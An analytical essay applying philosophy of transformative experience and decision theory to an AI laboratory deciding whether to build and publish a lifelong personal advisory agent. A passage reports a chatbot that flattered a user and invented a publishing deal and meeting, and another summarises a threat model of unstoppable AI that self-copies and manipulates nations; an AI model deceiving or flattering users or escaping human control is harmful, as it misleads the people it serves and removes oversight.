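# Deciding on irreversible AI capabilities whose value can only be learned by experience

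## Choices whose value is learned only by living through them

A transformative choice has at least one option that leads to an experience that changes the chooser in two ways. It teaches them what the experience is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and it changes their core preferences or sense of who they are. The example philosophers discuss most is having a first child. Other examples include a deaf adult's decision to take a cochlear implant, a religious conversion, and going to war. L. A. Paul gave the subject its current vocabulary in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), and Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described much of the same difficulty in 2006. Both philosophers asked whether a person can make such a choice rationally. AI companies can face a version of this question when they consider building something that will accompany people through life in a way nobody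 has yet experienced.

Paul distinguishes epistemic from personal transformation. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like, which they could not know without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or sense of who they are. Tasting Vegemite, the salty Australian yeast spread, for the first time is epistemically transformative but, for nearly everybody, not personally transformative. Personal transformation can also happen without a new experience. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) gives the example of a pill that scrambles someone's brain.

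### Expected value and the missing entry

Both philosophers had in mind the standard of rationality from decision theory, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *The Transformative Experience*, a recorded talk, Paul (2014) imagines a traveller at breakfast in Thailand who can have pineapple, which she knows and likes, or durian, a strong-smelling fruit she has never tasted. The numbers below are illustrative, with values on a scale from 0 to 10.

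| Option | Value if the fruit is ripe (probability 0.8) | Value if it is unripe (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 7 | 2 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6 |
| Durian | unknown | unknown | undefined |

The traveller knows the probabilities for durian as well as those for pineapple, but she can't calculate durian's expected value because she doesn't know how much she would like it. Other people's reports help her little, since some find durian repulsive and others call it the king of fruits.

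Under ordinary uncertainty, a person knows what each outcome is worth but not which one will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning, where a win pays $105. The bettor can calculate the expected value as 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. Someone who has never tasted durian can't do this even if they are certain of getting a ripe one, because they don't know what value to assign to eating it.

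Decision theorists have other rules for people who are short of information. Maximin tells the chooser to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, and it would reject the football bet because losing $100 is worse than not playing. Maximax picks the option with the best possible outcome and would accept the bet. But Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, points out that each of these rules still compares the values of outcomes, so someone who cannot supply the values cannot apply the rule. She also doesn't think it helps to split the unknown outcome into "tastes delicious" and "tastes disgusting", because the chooser would still have to know how intense the delight or disgust would be. She accepts that ordinary people choose rationally with rough values, but claims that in these cases they cannot get even rough ones.

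### Paul's argument

Paul's reason for leaving the cell empty comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the thesis that all facts are physical facts. Paul takes no side on physicalism and relies only on the claim that Mary does not know what seeing red is like before she leaves.

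Paul then adds that because Mary does not know what red will look like to her, she also does not know which feelings, beliefs and desires seeing it will cause in her, or what having them will be like. Colour might delight or terrify her, so she cannot know what leaving the room is worth to her. Jackson's Mary has a complete science and might be able to predict her own brain states and work out her responses from them, but Paul sets this aside because nobody making a real choice has that science. Chang thinks Paul's argument equivocates on "what it is like". In Jackson's story the phrase means the bare sensation, while in Paul's it also covers a person's attitudes and emotional responses, and Mary might know a fair amount about those from other people and from her own past.

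Paul thinks a person who has never had a child is in Mary's position. Looking after a niece can teach someone how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but it doesn't give them the experience of pregnancy, the hormonal changes, or the attachment to their own child, whose character nobody can know beforehand. Some new parents feel elated and others become depressed.

Reuter and Messerli (2018) lay out the argument in four premises in *Transformative Decisions*. "Subjective value" here means the value of what an outcome is like for the person who experiences it.

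1. For at least one outcome of a transformative choice, the chooser cannot know the subjective value.
2. Subjective value plays the central role in the choice.
3. If both of those claims are true, the chooser cannot rank the options.
4. A choice can be rational only if the chooser can rank the options.

It follows that transformative choices cannot be rational.

The claim that the value is unknowable rests on the examples of Mary and the Vegemite. Paul limits it to experiences about which people are unsure how they would respond, since everybody knows without trying it that being eaten by a shark would be horrible. Chang argues that if some wholly unfamiliar experiences have an obvious value, unfamiliarity alone cannot make the value of the others unknowable, and Paul needs to explain what does.

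The claim that subjective value is central to these choices is about how people make them. Paul supports it by citing guides for prospective parents in her culture, which tell readers to picture themselves in five or ten years and ask whether they would be happy. She grants that a king who needs an heir, or a farmer who needs workers, can decide to have a child without asking this. Reuter and Messerli asked people how much various criteria counted in such decisions and found that what the outcome would be like was often a minor consideration.

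A prospective parent knows plenty about costs, careers and a partner's wishes, but Paul argues that this may not be enough to rank the options, because the value of the experience itself is unknown and may be large. Someone might want a child to pass on their genes, and could put a value on that, but parenthood could turn out to be so wonderful or miserable that the experience outweighs it. The total value of having a child would then be unknown too. The weight of the unknown part differs from one choice to another, so it has to be assessed for each one.

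Reuter and Messerli take the conclusion that the choice is "not rational" to mean that it is outside the reach of rationality, not that the chooser is foolish. Paul is harsher in places. She thinks someone who writes a number in the cell anyway is making a mistake, even if the number turns out to be right, because they had no evidence for it. She says the same of people who decide against having children because of what they expect parenthood to be like for them, since they are relying on the same empty cell.

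Many philosophers have resisted Paul's argument. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), like Chang, reply that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Paul proposes choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become.

### When the chooser's preferences change

Paul's best-known example, *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), opens her book. The reader has a single chance to become a vampire, and the change is permanent. All the reader's friends have already accepted. They are delighted and say that life now has a meaning it lacked before, but that a mere human cannot understand what it is like. As with the durian, the reader faces an empty cell, because they cannot know the value of being a vampire without becoming one. The friends' testimony is also a problem, because they once had interests and views similar to the reader's but now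 judge their lives by vampires' preferences.

This is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the other one were completely solved. Pettigrew (2017) distinguishes between two effects an experience can have, changing what a person knows and changing what a person values and how much. In her 2014 talk, Paul illustrates the change in values with a woman who is happily child-free and regards this as part of who she is. Suppose that all the research and all her friends agree that she would love being a parent once she was one. For illustration, say she now rates her present life at 7 and parenthood at 2, but as a parent she would rate parenthood at 9. Her table then has two conflicting values for parenthood, rather than a missing one.

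If she uses the 9, she gives up a self she values for one she does not want to become, which Paul describes as a kind of self-alienation. If she uses the 2, she disregards the best available evidence about how her life would go. More evidence will not settle which number to use, because the 9 already rests on good evidence. The problem may not be new. Arvan's entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020) reports R. A. Briggs's objection that shifting preferences are a problem for decision theory with or without a transformative experience. That seems right, but it does not help her choose between the two numbers.

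### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit had written about changing preferences earlier, without using the Mary thought experiment. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. In very small decisions, a person has no reason to prefer either option, as with two identical tins on a shelf, and simply picks one. Big decisions have four features: they alter the beliefs and desires at the centre of a person (they are "core-affecting"), they are irrevocable, the person makes them in full awareness of both facts, and the option not taken casts a shadow over the life that follows. One standard illustration is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry and presumably could not think about the marriage afterwards without thinking about the throne.

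Her argument, as Chang reconstructs it, depends on what she calls the rationality base, the set of beliefs and desires from which a person draws reasons. A big decision replaces the old base with a new one. The two bases may rank the options in opposite orders, and no stable set of preferences spans both to settle which ranking counts. Chang answers that decision theory already has a default for such cases: go by one's present preferences, informed by what one expects to prefer later.

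A story from Ullmann-Margalit shows that the difficulty of such choices has little to do with missing information. A man hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring like his friends. Eventually he had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. She answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" The man had correctly foreseen his new personality, but this did not help because he had objected to having that personality's preferences.

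The essay's subtitle, "Opting, Converting, Drifting", names three ways a life can change at its core, a contrast Ullmann-Margalit had already drawn in a 1984–85 yearbook essay, *Opting*. In opting, the big decision proper, a person knows the alternatives and what is at stake but has to leap without sufficient reasons. In converting, a new conviction takes hold of someone, and the choice that follows no longer feels open to them. Saul on the road to Damascus is the familiar example, though Ullmann-Margalit also counts conversions into and out of communism. In drifting, a person takes one ordinary step after another and ends up in a different life without ever having decided on it. They never draw up a table, because no single step seems to deserve one. Love often works this way. Smiling at a stranger transforms nobody, nor does a later coffee or dinner, yet decades on the two people may hardly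 recognise who they were.

She also notes that a decision can be rare for the person who makes it but common in the population. Most people marry, but only once or twice. An institution therefore deals with marriage as a frequent event, and can use incentives to influence other people's big decisions.

### Why irreversibility matters

Not knowing what an outcome is worth matters little when the chooser can safely try it. The traveller in Thailand can take one bite of durian and stop. At worst she loses part of a breakfast, and from then on she can compare durian with pineapple. For low-stakes cases like this, Paul suggests trying the new thing for the sake of discovery or flipping a coin. Becoming a vampire allows no such trial. The person learns what the outcome is worth only once it is permanent, which is too late to guide the choice. If the choice was a mistake, she must live with it for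 the rest of a vampire's long life.

Refusing can be irreversible too. The vampires make their offer only once, so a person who declines in order to think it over has declined for good. Having a child can't be undone, but someone who postpones it keeps the option for some years before losing it. Anyone who treats waiting as the safe choice has to check that the option will still be available.

Sampling is also less reliable when the experience changes a person's preferences. It works for durian because someone who has taken a bite still judges by the same tastes as before. But a trial long enough to show what a new life is like may also change the person who was going to judge it. One of the vampire friends says, "I'd never go back, even if I could." If everybody is free to leave but nobody wants to once inside, the option to leave protects the original chooser much less than it appears to.

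### A laboratory and its personal agent

In a hypothetical case, an AI laboratory has a design for a personal agent that would keep a record of what its user tells it over many years and draw on that record to give advice. The record would include a quarrel with a sister six years ago and a job the user nearly took. The user could ask the agent whether to move house or marry. Nobody has spent a decade with such an adviser, so nobody can say what that would be like, and ten years of its advice could well change what the user wants.

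The laboratory must decide whether to create the capability (the build decision) and, later, whether to let others use it (the release decision). It is considering the most open form of release, which is to publish the agent's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the agent behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers could then run and modify the agent.

Building the agent and publishing it are worth treating as separate decisions because they differ in what the laboratory can still undo. After building the agent, the laboratory can keep it in-house, let a few staff live with it for a while, or delete it. After publishing it, the laboratory cannot recall the copies that strangers hold. Building still carries risks, because someone may steal the weights and a company that has paid for a finished product will feel some pressure to sell it. But deciding to build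 the agent does not commit the laboratory to publishing it, and the laboratory will know more by the time it makes that second decision.

Both of Paul's problems appear in the laboratory's table. The laboratory can estimate the cost of training and guess at the number of downloads, but the cell for what ten years with the agent would be worth to a user is empty. If the agent changes what its users care about, there will also be two candidate numbers for that cell, one based on what users care about before they start and the other on what they care about afterward.

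Unlike a person deciding whether to become a vampire or a parent, the laboratory makes a choice whose result other people live with. Its staff may be opting, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, aware of the alternatives as they choose. The users will more probably drift. A user asks for a reminder one week and for help with a difficult email the next, and never decides, in the years that follow, whether to transform their life.

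A laboratory has one advantage because it is deciding about strangers. Paul accepts that a person could make a transformative choice impersonally, from facts about how people in general respond to an experience, but she finds this unsatisfying because the person would be leaving their own perspective out of a decision about their own life. Her objection applies much less to a laboratory, which can think in terms of a whole population, like Ullmann-Margalit's institution. But the laboratory would need facts from people who have already lived with this kind of agent for years, and there are no such people before the first release.

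## Checking whether an AI decision is a choice of this kind

Most decisions about AI products are uncertain only in the ordinary way, like the bet on the football team. Four questions help to pick out the decisions that are harder than this:

1. Does the value of the capability depend on what it is like to live with it?
2. Could anyone know that value before people have lived with it?
3. Would using the capability change what people value?
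4. Can anyone undo the step?

A choice is transformative, in Paul's sense, if the answers to the first three questions are yes, no and yes. Reversibility is not part of that definition, but it affects how much the other answers matter. All four answers are matters of degree and can change as a product moves from a trial to mass use.

### Value, foreknowledge and change

Much of the value of an AI capability does not depend on what it is like to have it around. A program that reads chest scans is valuable because it finds tumours, which a hospital can count. The personal agent would also do countable things, such as reminding its user of appointments. But the laboratory mainly hopes to offer years of advice, whose value could not be measured by counting.

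Paul asked what a particular chooser can know beforehand, which is a narrower question than whether anyone could know this. The answer varies from person to person. In an exchange described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul replied that becoming a parent may not be transformative for such a person, because the transforming experience came earlier. An institution can also draw on what other people know. A government planning its family policy can ask millions of parents, even though each prospective parent still faces Paul's problem. An institution is unable to learn about an experience beforehand only if nobody has had it or anything close to it.

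People can disagree about what counts as "close." Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), whose work the same entry describes, argue that people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar things by reasoning from the most similar familiar ones. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes has good reason to try a yellow one. Many new AI models are similar enough to earlier ones to be judged this way. The method works less well for an experience unlike any the person has had, such as gaining a new sense.

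Almost any product changes what people like, so the question about values needs a threshold. Psychological research cited in the entry suggests one. People tend to regard moral traits and personality as most central to who someone is, and they also see losing a feature that shapes how a person lives, such as being a philosopher, as a drastic change. By that standard, an assistant transforms its user if it gradually persuades them that they owe nothing to their parents, but not if it gives them a taste for jazz.

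It is harder to tell whether the assistant caused the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, sets out criteria for recognising conversations that have distorted a user's values. The criteria exclude users who reflect on an assistant's view and come to hold it as authentically their own, and users whose doubts come from therapy or a religious community. They are too narrow for a release decision, because someone who has learned from an assistant and is better for it has still changed, and will judge the assistant by their new values.

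An assistant can also affect people's values by keeping those values from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from a user's past preferences ignores who that user may become, and could keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. In the paper's model of a population, stronger anchoring to past preferences left people worse off, though the system might offset some of the harm by quickly updating its picture of them. A model can't show how large the effect would be among real users. Still, a laboratory can't assume that its agent has no effect on people's values just because it defers to what they already want.

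### Deciders that have no experiences

The main objection to putting these questions to a laboratory is that Paul's argument concerns one person wondering what their own life will be like, and laboratories and states have no inner lives. On this view, a ministry that doesn't know what an outcome is worth just lacks information in the usual way and should gather more.

One reply is that these organisations choose experiences for other people. If the laboratory cares about its users, it needs to know what the personal agent is worth to them, so its table has the empty cell too. But once many people have lived with the agent, the laboratory can reasonably fill that cell using how people in general respond. The reply therefore supports the claim that the value is unknowable only for capabilities that nobody has yet lived with.

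The reply is stronger when preferences change, because having many users doesn't remove the conflict between what they valued before and what they value afterwards. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, discuss how lawmakers can evaluate their interventions by whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". They argue that this standard is indeterminate for certain decisions. A decision about an agent that changes what its users value would be a natural example. *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with Paul, raises the same difficulty about social media.

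A whole population can go through such a change together. *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?*, an essay in political philosophy, treats a move from autocracy to democracy as a transformative experience for the citizens and considers how they could still choose it rationally. They may have made decisions democratically in their families or neighbourhoods. They may think they owe democracy to one another whatever it turns out to be like. They can also look at how people fared in countries that started from a similar position. Some of this applies to AI. A state might have a strong enough moral reason to build a system that prevents deaths, whatever living with it is like. But unlike a country becoming a democracy today, the first laboratory to release a lifelong AI adviser has no earlier cases to study.

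Another reply to the objection needs no claim about inner experience. Societies often find out what a technology does only by using it, which is a problem for states and companies as much as for individuals. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

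*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains both halves of the dilemma. A young technology keeps changing, and its effects become clear only after people have built it into products and adjusted their behaviour around it. By then some of those people have an interest in keeping it.

The dilemma doesn't always hold. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) argues that changes in how science and innovation work have cast doubt on its three assumptions, which concern time, knowledge and power. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes cases in which regulators coped. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. In civil aviation, where failures are rare and hard to predict, engineers and operators have built precautions into equipment, training and routines. The article finds more trouble where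 the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with the effect of smartphones on adolescents' social lives, and where people use one loose name for many different capabilities, as with AI. A personal agent is difficult for both reasons, since its harms depend on how people respond to it and its name covers many different capabilities.

Collingridge's kind of ignorance is milder than Paul's. Mary could not learn what red looks like from any amount of reading, but a society might learn a good deal about a technology from a well-designed pilot. So a laboratory does not face Paul's problem in the form a prospective parent does, and the objection is right about that. But a laboratory can still be unable to value an outcome until the people affected have lived with it, and by then the laboratory may have lost control of the technology.

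### How hard each step is to undo

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he measured this by control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. In case studies that included nuclear power, high-rise buildings and the US space shuttle, he looked for signs of an inflexible technology, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Training a large AI model shows several of these signs. Published weights show hardly any, since they are cheap to copy and run on any suitable computer, but those properties also make them impossible to recall. Collingridge's signs are therefore a good guide to how hard it is for an owner to change course, but are less useful for a technology that anyone can copy.

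*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) covers both cases by defining a change as practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it once it has happened. The paper takes its account of irreversibility from Verbruggen, who gave three criteria: the effects last a long time, revoking them is impossible or extremely costly, and the change creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons are another example because they permanently altered the calculations of great powers. A more minor example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, patented in 1878, which many people now consider inferior but which is very unlikely to change.

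This definition applies to changes in the world, so an act that nobody can take back does not always produce a practically irreversible change. For example, if the laboratory published the agent's weights and everyone moved to a rival product within a year, copies would remain on old disks but little else would be different.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" for AI that could change society in a practically irreversible way, not for AI that gives anyone a new kind of experience. They distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would be comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

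In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) use a stricter notion. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people then alive could stop or reverse that change, even if they all agreed to. In their usage, transformative AI has to meet only the first condition, so people might still be able to stop it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make practical irreversibility part of the meaning of "transformative", but this is a weaker requirement than Critch and Krueger's second condition. For example, everybody on Earth could agree to switch off the power stations, but the harm would be so great that the use of electricity is irreversible in practice.

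Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that might make a system prepotent: outdoing the world's best scientists and engineers combined, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people could intervene, and manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. A system can also become prepotent after deployment, so a laboratory that judged it stoppable at release would have to keep checking.

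These ideas can be applied to the steps that a laboratory and its customers might take.

| Step | Who could still undo it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The laboratory, by deleting it | The money spent, and staff who know that the design works |
| Hosted access, where the model runs on the laboratory's computers | The laboratory, by closing the service | Changes in the users, and any copies of their records |
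| Published weights | Nobody can recall every copy, though states may restrict their use | Copies and modified versions |
| Dependence of institutions | Governments or whole industries, slowly and at great cost | Lost skills, and procedures that assume the system is there |
| Loss of the ability to stop a system | Nobody, even if everyone agreed | The system's effects, which people might still be able to steer |

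Institutions can become dependent on a system without anyone publishing its weights. If hospitals dismissed their schedulers and relied on a hosted model, the laboratory could still switch the model off, but patients would suffer. Closing a service can also do irreversible harm. A user who has confided in the personal agent for six years would lose something with no functional equivalent if the laboratory deleted the record. The power to withdraw hosted access is therefore most useful in the first months and becomes less useful each year as people come to depend on the service.

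### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory has a new coding model that does the same work as its predecessor in half the time. Nearly all of its value is in hours saved and bugs avoided, which the laboratory can measure. Programmers who have used the old model can predict fairly well how they will feel about the new one, and it is unlikely to change what they care about. This is an ordinary uncertain choice, even if the laboratory publishes the weights. Publication would be hard to undo, and the laboratory should take care over possible misuse, but it could still put rough values on the outcomes. If the extra speed let the model run a software company unsupervised, that would be a different capability, and the laboratory would have to ask the four questions again.

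The personal agent is a much better candidate. Diaries, old friends and existing AI assistants each resemble part of it, so people can judge some of its value in advance, but none of them comes close to the whole. There are already signs that such an adviser could change what people aim for. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot went from praising his poems to promising him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and it sent him to a meeting that never took place. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office. Ji calls the case extreme, and because the chatbot made everything up, it tells us little about how an honest adviser would affect people. But it does suggest how much months of conversation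 can lead a person to hope for. The laboratory could undo a small hosted trial of the agent more easily than its publication.

A system that outperforms people at most work is harder to classify as a whole. People already know what many of its benefits would be worth, such as cheaper medicine or a shorter wait for surgery. But they don't know what it would be like to live in a society that hardly needs anyone's work. Retired people and heirs have some idea of life without a job, but they live among people who still have one. Losing a profession can also change a person's sense of who they are. So the choice is probably transformative for a great many people, even though much of its value is easy to estimate.

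Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect radically transformative AI to come from a single system, or many separate services, that can do most economically relevant tasks. Such systems would not automatically be prepotent, because people might be able to shut them down as long as they controlled the computers and kept enough of the skills to do the work themselves. But a system that was better than people at most work would probably also be good at research and persuasion, which are close to the capabilities that worry Critch and Krueger. A laboratory would need to settle whether it could stop the system before giving much thought to what living with it would be like.

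### Two errors

The word "transformative" makes it easy to assume that a product's value cannot be known in advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that by 2018 Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House had all published claims that AI was transforming finance, the world or American life, but none of these claims implies that the value of a particular product is unknowable. If the makers of the faster coding model said that nobody could tell what it was worth until the world had tried it, they would be avoiding a test that a few dozen programmers could finish in two weeks. Opponents of a release can make the same mistake by treating a measurable risk as unknowable. Even when a choice is transformative, some of its effects can be estimated. The laboratory can estimate what the personal agent will cost to run and how often it will leak a user's secrets, even if it cannot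 estimate the value of ten years with the agent.

The opposite error is to treat a transformative choice as if it only needed more data. Suppose the laboratory asks 1,000 people how much they would value an AI adviser they had used for ten years, and then asks another 100,000. The larger sample makes the average more precise, but the answers are still guesses by people who have never had such an adviser. A one-year trial would provide better evidence, but if 90% of the participants said afterwards that they would never give it up, that figure alone would not show whether the adviser had served their values or changed them.

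Ji warns that AI systems can make this error when they advise people, by presenting deep uncertainty about someone's future as ordinary uncertainty. A probability or a score can make that future look more settled than it is. A forecast in a laboratory's planning document can mislead its managers in the same way.

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that asking a more capable AI system for the missing value would not solve the problem either. If people cannot know even in principle which option has the highest expected value, he argues, an AI system cannot tell them. Philosophers who think one can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like would reject his premise. But they would also want evidence about the experience itself, which another 100,000 guesses would not provide.

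## Estimating the value of an outcome no one can yet imagine

Many of Paul's critics think the value of an experience can be estimated, at least roughly, before anyone has had it. They distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is, and argue that a person can have evidence about its value without having had it.

### The mystery box

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) uses Jackson's example of Mary in her black-and-white room. A flyer tells her about a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands have gone in, all say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary doesn't know what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too, so it would be rational for her to go in. The Stanford Encyclopedia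 of Philosophy retells the case with a "mystery box" that people look into.

The case challenges Paul's step from not knowing what an experience is like to being unable to judge its value. Two people can have the same sensation and value it differently. Mary might like sweet food best, for example, and her guard salty food. So learning the value of an experience requires evidence about people's preferences, and someone can get that evidence without having the sensation. People often rely on such evidence to judge bad experiences. Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement does not know what it is like, but can be confident that it would be terrible.

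Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agreed, in correspondence, that Mary could rationally trust the other customers. Paul thinks the problem arises with experiences such as parenthood, about which people disagree widely. Her critics reply that disagreement is a familiar problem and has nothing to do with the experience being new. They distinguish "qualia-ignorance", not knowing what a particular experience is like, from "which-ignorance", not knowing which of several experiences one will have. Someone walking home under a grey sky knows what rain feels like but not whether they will get wet, so they have only which-ignorance. The critics argue that Mary seems unable to value seeing red mainly because she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her, which is the which-ignorance that decision theory is designed to handle.

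They also argue that Paul's original argument would wrongly rule out rational choice in everyday decisions. If Mary escaped and someone asked her on a date, there would be a small chance that accepting would one day make her a parent. To calculate the expected value of accepting, she would need a value for parenthood, which on Paul's view she cannot assign before becoming a parent. She therefore could not rationally accept or decline the date. Paul's later work concentrates on high-stakes choices, which also involve conflicting testimony and changes in preferences.

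The mystery box helps the laboratory with the personal agent less than it helps Mary, because nobody has tried the agent yet. Dougherty and colleagues describe two other sources of evidence. One is behaviour. Anyone can see that a dog chasing a tennis ball along a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. But this also requires somebody who is already having the experience. The other is resemblance to familiar experiences. Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, so a person revolted by soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies should expect to dislike it. Before the agent's first trial, resemblance is nearly all the evidence the laboratory has. The laboratory can use it to put a rough value in the cell, but with much less evidence than Mary has for the closet.

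### Averaging over possible valuations

Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* gives a method for turning rough evidence into a number. An ordinary decision table lists the ways the world might turn out, such as a fruit being ripe or unripe. Pettigrew adds the ways the chooser's own valuation might turn out. A prospective parent's table then has one cell for becoming a parent and valuing it at 10, another for becoming a parent and valuing it at 3, and so on, instead of a single cell for parenthood with an unknown value. The value in each cell is known because it is part of the cell's description. The chooser is uncertain only about which cell they will end up in, so they can assign probabilities to the cells and calculate an expected value in the usual way.

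*Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew 2017) gives an example with invented figures. Pettigrew is deciding whether to apply to adopt a child and is certain he would succeed. Of existing parents, 10% value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If he knows nothing that sets him apart from them, he can use these proportions as his probabilities. The expected value of applying is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12), or −0.8. If life without a child counts as 0, he should not apply, even though 70% of the parents value being one. A survey that asked only whether parents were glad to be parents would have favoured applying, because it would not have measured how bad parenthood was for the other 30%.

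The laboratory can do the same for its agent. The illustrative figures below represent the value of ten years with the agent to the people who use it, and not releasing it counts as 0. Later sections discuss where the probabilities could come from.

| How ten years with the agent turn out | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users gain an adviser who helps them live better | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
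| Users gain a modest convenience | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Users lose the ability to run their own lives | −20 | 0.2 | −4 |
| Expected value of releasing | | | 1.6 |

On these numbers the laboratory should release the agent, since 1.6 is more than 0.

People often choose well without calculating. Pettigrew notes that Paul's challenge is to decision theory as a guide to deliberation, and that it has no force if the theory only evaluates the choices people end up making. By the second standard, someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would has chosen rationally if taking it was in fact the best bet. A laboratory that has to explain its decision to its board or a regulator can't rely on that standard, because it needs reasons it can state beforehand. It therefore needs numbers or an adequate substitute for them.

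The numbers assigned to outcomes must also have a meaning. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) explains a common way to give them one, developed by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The best outcome gets 10 and the worst gets 0. If a person is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for sure and taking a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the middling outcome is worth 7.5 to them.

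The method can be used to check the laboratory's table. The scale runs from −20 to 10, so assigning 0 to not releasing means treating it as exactly as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst. If a manager would always choose not releasing over that gamble, the table doesn't match her preferences, and she must consider losing the ability to run one's own life worse than −20.

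Randell objects that the method assumes a risk has no value beyond its possible outcomes. She argues that mountaineers would not value climbing in the same way if it were safe, and she thinks the risks of becoming a teacher, such as growing as jaded as one's colleagues, are part of what makes coming through them worthwhile. Asking such people which gambles they would accept could therefore give the wrong value for the experience. The objection probably matters less for the agent, since few people would want an adviser for the risk that it might ruin them.

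Averaging also hides a difference that matters when choosing for a population. The 0.2 in the last row might mean that one in five users will end up unable to run their own lives, or that there is a one-in-five chance that every user will. The average is 1.6 either way. In the first case, the laboratory can be almost certain that a large release will harm many people, and might learn to recognise those people early. In the second, the release will probably harm nobody in this way, but could harm everyone.

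### Outcomes missing from the table

Pettigrew thinks that possible valuations are easy to list because they are just numbers, and anyone can write down −30 without knowing what an outcome is like. But the laboratory chose 10, 2 and −20 by thinking of three ways that life with the agent might go. If it had thought of a fourth, it might have added another number.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, treat this as the central problem. They see a transformative choice as one in which the chooser anticipates awareness growth, or becoming able to conceive of possibilities they could not previously describe. Villiger (2024) explains in a review of the debate that the set of possible outcomes itself expands. This goes beyond which-ignorance. The person walking under the grey sky has a complete list of outcomes,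 wet or dry, and doesn't know which will come true. Someone who bought an early mobile phone might have wondered whether the calls would be clear, but would hardly have listed a family dinner with everybody looking at a screen as a possible outcome.

A planner cannot describe such outcomes in advance but can expect some to occur. Steele and Stefánsson propose that the planner's current attitudes should cohere with the attitudes the planner expects to have after their awareness grows. The idea resembles a familiar rule about probabilities. If a forecaster is sure that tomorrow's data will lead her to raise her estimate of the chance of a flood, she should raise it today.

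Suppose a laboratory sees a 30% chance that a year of trials will reveal something it had never considered, after which it would value releasing at −8. Otherwise, it expects to value releasing at 2. The average is 0.3 × (−8) + 0.7 × 2, or −1. (These figures are also illustrative.) If the laboratory still values releasing at 1.6 today, it is being incoherent, because it is ignoring a surprise to which it already gives a 30% chance, even though it cannot say what the surprise would be.

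The laboratory can't use coherence to work out how likely a surprise is or whether it will be pleasant, so an optimist and a pessimist can both be coherent. Requiring coherence also makes sense only if the planner regards their later attitudes as better informed. A person who expects to love an adviser because it will have flattered them for years has no reason to adopt that attitude now. A later section discusses which changes in values a planner should defer to.

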